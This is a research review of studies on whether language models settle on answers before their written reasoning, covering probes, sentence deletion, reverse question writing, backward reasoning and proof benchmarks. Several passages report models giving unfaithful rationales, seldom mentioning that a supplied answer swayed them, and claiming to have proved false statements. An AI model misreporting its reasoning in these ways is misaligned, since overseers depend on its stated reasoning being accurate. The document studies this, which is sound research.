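Guessing among ten digits would score 10%, so the models had made a little progress before they began to write. But the probes could not read either value reliably until the chain had begun. B became readable around the point where the model wrote "B = 5", and A only near the end. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on three-step problems. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe read its value more than 44% of the time, which suggests that the model didn't compute it.

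Kudo and colleagues then tested what the answer depended on by copying internal states from a model solving one problem into the same model as it solved another. Replacing the states for the last part of the chain often changed the model's answer to that of the first problem, for example from 6 to 7, but replacing those for the question had little effect. The sub-answers worked similarly in Qwen2.5-7B. Its "5" depended on the "2 + 3" it had just written and hardly at all on the "2 + 3" in the question, though in some other models the sub-answers also depended a little on the question.

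This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows the model using the values it has written. It doesn't show why the model wrote those steps, a question Kudo and colleagues leave out of their study. The worked examples set the form of the chain, and the researchers kept its text fixed while they replaced the states. They also chose problems they expected to require written steps. Linear probes can also miss information. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes did little better than chance on long reasoning, and that only probes combining many positions succeeded.

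### Recall, calculation and training

The studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they tested different tasks.

| Study | Questions | Models | Sign of an answer before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Anachronisms, social behaviour | Ordinary, up to 9 billion parameters | Very strong (probe score 0.99–1.00) |
| Cox and colleagues | Logical deduction | The same | Weak to moderate (0.69–0.88) |
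| Kudo and colleagues | Two-step arithmetic | Ordinary, up to 34 billion | Weak (18–26% readable) |
| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU | Reasoning-trained, 120 and 671 billion | Strong |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | The same | Close to none |
| Datta and colleagues | Choosing a tool | Reasoning-trained, up to 30 billion | Strong (87–99% never changed) |
| Datta and colleagues | Numerical answers | The same | Weak (8–31% never changed) |

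Both ordinary and reasoning-trained models sometimes settle on an answer before they reason and sometimes reach it while reasoning. Which one happens seems to depend more on the type of question than on the type of training. Models tend to settle early when they can recall the answer or judge it immediately, and to find it while writing when they have to calculate or combine several facts.

Models differ in which questions they can answer from recall, though. On MMLU, a probe could read the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start of its reasoning, but a probe on the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and improved mostly in the second half. The larger model had probably memorized facts that the smaller one had to piece together. Multi-hop questions can involve either recall or reasoning, because models can combine two facts without writing anything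 down only some of the time.

### Removing one sentence at a time

If a model has already settled on its answer, deleting part of its reasoning should not change that answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and had the models answer again. "Necessity" is the share of removals that changed the answer. They also gave the models each sentence alone, and "sufficiency" is how often that one sentence was enough to recover the original answer. These are some of their results, in percent.

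| | Necessity, positive or negative review | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that much of this reasoning is decoration. They put Kimi-K2.5's mathematics in a separate category, "scaffolding", because writing steps raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 96% even though no particular step seemed to matter. They think models use their steps when developers have trained them to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

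Some of the high figures are hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed at random after each deletion would change its answer about half the time, but o4-mini's recorded answer changed 88% of the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, so many of its replies were probably not valid answers. OpenAI also doesn't release o4-mini's full reasoning, so the researchers could only delete sentences from what OpenAI chose to show.

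The same problem affects the scaffolding category. Without written steps, Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0% and 3% on the reviews. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but a model that merely couldn't reason should still have been right half the time by guessing. The evidence about training is also weak, partly because they classified Grok-4 as lacking this training based on its behavior in their tests.

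The low figures have a different problem. The answer may stay the same after a deletion because the steps are redundant. Suppose a model solves the earlier committee problem by dividing 210 by 6, then checks the result with the standard formula and gets 35 again. Deleting any one sentence leaves enough to reach 35, and the model can also redo the missing step from the question. Every sentence then has a necessity of zero, even if the model used all of them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often recovered the correct answer from other steps after researchers interfered with an important one.

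Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection, but their reply fails. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity could be as high as 1/k. GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But 1/k is only an upper limit. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because if a deletion breaks one, the other still works.

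Their follow-up test supports the redundancy explanation. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a made-up review contained a single clue, and 35% of the time when it contained conflicting clues, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". The model seems to have used individual steps more when the rest of the text didn't all point to the same answer.

A better test would detect steps that act as a backup. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's "True Thinking Score" is the average size of the two effects, regardless of direction. If changing the committee check moved the probability by 0.01 with the earlier steps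 intact and by 0.60 with them changed, the check would score 0.305, even though it would have seemed irrelevant in the deletion test.

Many steps still mattered very little. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote moved the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. In a further test, removing the lower-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring ones quickly reduced it. These were reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't make every step matter. But some steps mattered a great deal, and they were mixed in with the others, which doesn't fit a model that has simply settled on its answer in advance.

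### When a visible answer competes with the reasoning

In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put answers and reasoning into the prompt and varied how visible the answer was. They used 158 Chinese questions that resemble familiar puzzles but have small changes, so that a remembered solution gives the wrong result. The models had written the reasoning themselves, with the correct answer in view. The table shows average accuracy for the five models that took all the tests, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

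| Added to the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5 |
| Reasoning that contains the answer | 77.0 |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9 |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5 |
| Nothing | 28.6 |

Wu and colleagues report averages of 84.75% with the answer and 28.17% with nothing added, which include five models that did not take the other tests. They conclude that models anchor on final answers more than on reasoning, and that much apparent reasoning may be rationalization after the fact.

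The falling scores don't establish that models settle on an answer before they reason, because hiding the answer removes information, and any reasoner would do worse without it. The reasoning alone still raised accuracy by 18 points after all sentences revealing the answer were deleted.

The better evidence comes from prompts in which the answer and the reasoning disagreed. Models were right 56.6% of the time when the prompt gave the correct answer with the original puzzle's reasoning, and 41.4% of the time when it gave the original puzzle's answer with correct reasoning. When the answer and reasoning were both wrong, models were right 8.1% of the time. On average, the answer in the prompt affected accuracy more than the reasoning did. The gap was 39 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 3 points for one version of Grok 3 Mini.

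The models could also reject a supplied answer when told it was wrong. When OpenAI's o3 was warned that a correct answer was incorrect, its accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. Wu and colleagues treat the accuracy that other models kept after such warnings as a sign of how strongly they anchor, but a model might also have kept the answer because it had checked it. Because the experimenters supplied the answers, the study measures how much weight models give to an answer they can see, not whether they form their own before reasoning.

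### An early answer can have a faithful rationale

A rationale can be faithful even if the model settled on its answer before writing it. For example, a model might recall that Hield was the MVP and that he plays for Sacramento, settle on the Kings, and then write down those two facts. The same rationale would be unfaithful if the model had picked the Kings because the name often appears near the word "MVP".

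Reasoning written after an early answer can still change that answer, even when the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Cox and colleagues could predict nearly every answer to the anachronism questions in advance. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers they tested, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model.

At other times the reasoning is sound but doesn't affect the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that settled on its answer to a question about a car wash before reasoning. Its reasoning covered the relevant factors sensibly and touched on the crucial one, where the car already was, but the answer didn't take that into account.

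Even when a model settles on its answer late, its rationale may be unfaithful because it may omit something that influenced the answer. When Wu and colleagues supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose greatly, but only about 20% of the responses mentioned that it had been supplied.

Early answers matter most to the comparison between answering and explaining on recall questions. There, the question-only condition may often test how well a model explains an answer it has already predicted, much as models wrote rationales for their own guesses in the QUENCH quiz. On questions that need calculation, the comparison is closer to one between finding an answer and explaining a known one. Researchers could check this by making models answer before any reasoning, using more than one prompt wording, and then comparing the two conditions separately for questions where the model keeps its early answer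 and questions where it doesn't.

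## Tasks that stay hard when the answer is given

Language models have often done worse at writing a question to fit a given answer, or at recovering a missing part of a problem when given its answer, than at ordinary answering. This suggests that starting from an answer isn't easier in general. Mathematical proof is another test, because the model is given the conclusion and only has to justify it.

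### Writing a question for a given answer

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a one-sentence question that had no other answer. The question could not contain the answer. In the answer-given condition, a model connects a given question with its answer, but in this study it also had to invent the question.

The 3,443 answers fell into four groups: whole numbers from 100 to 999, numbers attached to a fact (such as 523 AD, the year Pope Hormisdas died), well-known names such as Vincent van Gogh, and obscure ones such as *The Hunt in the Forest*, Paolo Uccello's final painting. The same models also answered an ordinary question for each answer.

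When the answer was a number, models were much worse at writing a question to fit a given answer than at answering questions. For whole numbers, the gap was more than 80 percentage points for some Command R and LLaMA-3 models. When the answer was text, models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons. A second model graded the questions and agreed with people about 90% of the time, so grading errors could affect the small gaps but can't explain the largest ones.

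When GPT-4 had to write a question whose answer was 488, it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. That sum is 77, and GPT-4 gave that number when it later had to answer its own question.

This failure is strange because a trivial question, such as "What is 487 plus 1?", would have been valid, and the same method works for any number. Balepur and colleagues read samples of questions from three strong models and found that the invalid ones often combined several operations, while valid ones often needed only one, such as 25 times 25. The models seem to have produced complicated questions without working out the answers. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences encourages this, since people may favour complex replies even when the replies are wrong, but they did not test the idea.

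Some models hardly used the answer they were given. When given whole numbers as answers, LLaMA-3 70B wrote 379 duplicate questions, even though a question with one correct answer can't fit two different numbers. Claude 3 Haiku wrote "How many days are there in a year?" for the answer 800.

The better results with text are weak evidence that working from an answer is easier. A model given the answer "Vincent van Gogh" can ask about any of his paintings it remembers, whereas answering an ordinary question requires one particular fact.

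Models often answered their own invalid questions correctly. Claude 3 Opus did so in 33% of cases. Given the answer "127 countries", it asked how many United Nations members lack a veto in the Security Council. It later correctly answered 188, because five of the 193 members have a veto, so it had the knowledge to reject its own question.

Prompting GPT-4 to check the question it wrote did not close the gap between its accuracy at writing questions for given answers and its accuracy at answering questions. Asking it to reason first raised its question-writing accuracy by about 15 points, but left it well below its answering accuracy. Five worked examples didn't close the gap either, but two of them were sums of prime numbers, so they may have encouraged the kind of question that models got wrong.

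There appear to be no published results on this test for newer models. The models in the study were generally inconsistent on numbers, but GPT-4o, one of the most recent, was the exception, so the weakness may already have been fading in 2024.

### Recovering a missing part of a problem

Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models most of a problem together with its answer. One problem, which also appears among the flawed solutions in VAIR, is about Henry's 60-mile bike trip. In the "hiding" task, the model is told the answer, that Henry rode 25 miles between his two stops, and that the second stop was 15 miles before the end. It must work out how far he rode before the first stop, which is 20 miles.

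They also hid a word in each question of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four now-outdated models answering without written reasoning.

| | Answering the question | Recovering the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.2 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2 | 18.6 |

The comparison makes working backwards look harder than it is. The medical questions are multiple-choice, while a hidden word could be almost any noun. A guess also counted as correct only if it matched the hidden word exactly, even where another word would have made sense.

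Hidden numbers are a fairer test because they can usually be worked out from the rest of the problem. With five worked examples, GPT-3.5 recovered only 35.4% of the numbers hidden in GSM8K problems. Ranaldi and Pucci then had the model first rewrite each problem with the answer as part of the story. In one original problem, workers add x trees to a grove of 15, the question is how many trees there are in total, and the answer is given as 21. In the rewritten version, the total becomes 21 and the question is the value of x. With five examples of this kind of rewriting, GPT-3.5 recovered 56.7% of the hidden numbers.

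The two versions contain the same information, so the 21-point gain came from making the answer easier to use. GPT-3.5 could often do the subtraction once the problem looked ordinary.

In the "blanking" task, the model had to reconstruct the whole question. On the medical questions, GPT-4 scored 62.8 for similarity to the original when it had only an answer, and 90.2 when it also had the reasoning behind it. Much of the gain could come from copying the reasoning. For example, reasoning about the Henry problem normally mentions the distance "between his first and second stops", which is most of the question.

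More recent models still make mistakes on problems that suit backward reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, identified 171 problems in GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME that are quicker to solve by working back from the goal to the conditions. GPT-5 did better on these than small open models but still failed some. Like other large models, it sometimes overlooked possible cases or assumed things it hadn't proved. The problems don't supply their answers, so these failures have more to do with the direction of reasoning than with using a known answer.

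Working backwards can also help. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) tests models on logic problems in which they must decide whether a stated hypothesis follows from a set of premises. It reports that reasoning back from the hypothesis was 5.69% more accurate on average than reasoning forward from the premises, and 8.17% more accurate on ProofWriter, which has long chains of reasoning. The hypothesis indicates which premises could matter, so the model wastes less effort on ones that lead nowhere.

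### Training on reversed questions

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reversed problems to improve models' answers to ordinary ones. In its method, RevThink, a large "teacher" model writes training material for a smaller "student". For example, the teacher might be asked how many apples John and Emma have together if John has 3 and Emma has 2. It solves this, then writes and solves a reversed question: if John and Emma have 5 apples together and Emma has 2, how many does John have?

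The researchers kept an example only if the teacher's original solution reached the gold answer and the teacher judged the original and reversed questions consistent. The student then learned to solve the original question, write the reversed question, and solve that too. At test time, it received only ordinary questions.

RevThink differs from showing a model the answer and asking for reasons. In the reversed question, the 5 is a given fact and the answer is 3, which the question doesn't contain. The teacher saw the gold answer when it wrote the reversed question, but it still had to find the new unknown. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, use the RAVR prompt to tell their model to use the answer for "internal guidance" while writing the reasoning for it. A student trained with RevThink therefore never imitates reasoning written to reach an answer that was already given. Such reasoning lowered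 Qwen3-8B's scores in experiments by Lee and colleagues.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher, RevThink raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by an average of 13.5 percentage points across eight datasets. The gain was 6.8 points when compared with students trained only on the teacher's ordinary solutions, so much of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model.

The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. The best rival method gave the student a second correct solution to each question. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 60.9% with RevThink and 59.1% with that method, while Gemma scored 57.2% and 57.4%. On questions about dates, Mistral scored 70.4% with RevThink and 49.1% with the rival method. In competition mathematics, RevThink helped most with topics like counting and basic algebra. It made no significant difference in number theory, where Chen and colleagues think problems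 are harder to reverse.

To find out which part of the training mattered, they trained separate students on different parts. On the date questions, a student trained only on ordinary solutions scored 48.5%. Adding practice at writing reversed questions raised this to 62.8%, and adding practice at solving them raised it to 70.4%. Students trained only to solve reversed questions did much worse. On StrategyQA, such a student scored 52.4%, slightly below its 53.9% before training.

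The student models also remained bad at reversed problems. Their accuracy on a reversed version of GSM8K rose from 17.4% before training to 32.1% after RevThink. Training in both directions can therefore improve ordinary answering without making the reversed task easy.

Reversal can also be used to check answers. *CCQA* (2025) describes a system that samples several solutions from a small model. If no answer wins a majority, a second model writes a question from each solution, and the system picks the solution whose question is most like the original. If a solution is based on a misreading of the problem, the question written from it should be noticeably different from the original.

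### Competition answers and competition proofs

A proof problem gives the model a statement to prove. Many competitions, such as the American AIME, require only a number, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full arguments for six problems worth seven points each.

Models used to be noticeably better at giving correct answers than at reasoning correctly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier logic experiment in which final answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than the chains of thought. In its own tests, the gap was smaller in the best and largest models.

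Competition results have followed the same trend. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the IMO. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to score 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). A system from Huawei also scored 42, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants, according to *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026).

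By then, leading models had scored 95% to 100% on the AIME and a similar student tournament, so there is no longer much of a gap in competition mathematics between models' answers and their proofs. But the IMO is an imperfect example of a task where the answer is given, because some of its problems ask contestants to find a value and then prove it is correct.

### Research-level proofs

The gap is still large at research level. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) tests models on results from recent mathematics papers. One set of problems requires a final answer, while another supplies a theorem and requires a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These are the September 2026 scores in percent.

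| | Final answers | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2 | 17.0 |

The two sets contain different problems, so the difference in scores doesn't measure only how much harder it is to prove an answer than to find it. A model can also guess a final answer, and a Lean proof requires programming skill as well as mathematics. That may be why Claude Opus 5.5 had the best proof score even though two other models beat it on final answers. On the other hand, the researchers included only theorems whose proofs a person could reasonably write in Lean, and models score near zero without that selection.

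Proofs in ordinary prose don't require programming. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 398 theorems from 138 papers in theoretical computer science. Models received each theorem with its definitions and the earlier papers it relied on, but without the lemmas, the intermediate results used in the original proof. GPT-5.5 judged each proof in three separate runs, and the proof passed if at least two runs accepted it.

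On a single attempt, the best model proved 6.8% of the theorems. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 18.8% when it could revise its proof over ten rounds of criticism, and 23.6% when a theorem counted as proved if any of five such runs succeeded. The best system, which used GPT-5.5 to plan and revise a set of lemmas, reached 25.4% over five runs. A researcher checked ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct. These models predate GPT-6, which made a large advance in mathematics, so the current figure is probably higher.

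A lemma links what the solver knows to the conclusion of a proof, much as Buddy Hield does in the basketball question. Having GPT-5.5 first break the theorem into lemmas raised its success on one run from 15.1% to 18.3%. The gain was modest partly because the model had to find the lemmas itself, and they had to be easier to prove than the theorem but still enough to prove it.

Models don't always score this low on harder problems. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research problems in the second round of a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

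### Asking for a proof of something false

A model that can justify any conclusion should produce "proofs" of false statements. Dekoninck and colleagues test this by asking models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. One such claim is that in some nonabelian group of odd order, exactly 1 in 17 ordered pairs of elements commute.

When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. GPT-6 Astra never did so in its 168 responses on the harder August version. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it could not find a proof in the other 91. Weaker models still claim to have proved false statements. Every open model tested scored below the 66.7% that a model would get by always declining to give a proof.

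The result for GPT-6 Astra is good evidence against the idea that strong models will rationalize any claim they are given, at least in mathematics. But the prompt asked the model to "try" to prove the claim, which made it easier to admit failure than if the prompt had presented the conclusion as settled.

### How much the answer narrows the search

A supplied answer helps most when few lines of reasoning lead to it. In the basketball example, being told the team therefore helps more than being told the country. Being told that a theorem is true is more like being told the country. It rules out very few arguments, because anyone who sets out to prove the theorem already assumes it is true.

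The details of the statement can narrow the search much more. If a theorem describes "Algorithm 1" and states that it runs within a certain time, a model only has to analyse the algorithm. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote such theorems to state only that an algorithm with those properties exists, so the model also had to invent the algorithm.

How much better models seem at explaining a known answer than at finding one also depends on how strictly researchers check the reasoning, because one false step can ruin a proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such a step can be invisible because everything after it follows correctly. A reader who wants only a plausible explanation might therefore accept a proof that would fail a check in Lean, and conclude that models are much better at explaining answers than at finding them.

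A fair test would keep both features the same. Researchers could take a theorem that gives an exact value, ask a model to find and prove the value in some runs, and give it the value to prove in others. If they graded every proof by the same standard, the difference in grades would show how much being given the value helped.

A given answer may not help a model that uses it poorly, even when it determines the solution. In Henry's problem, the given answer of 25 miles determines where he first stopped, and the model's reply is easy to check. GPT-3.5 still failed on most problems of this kind until it rewrote them as ordinary questions.
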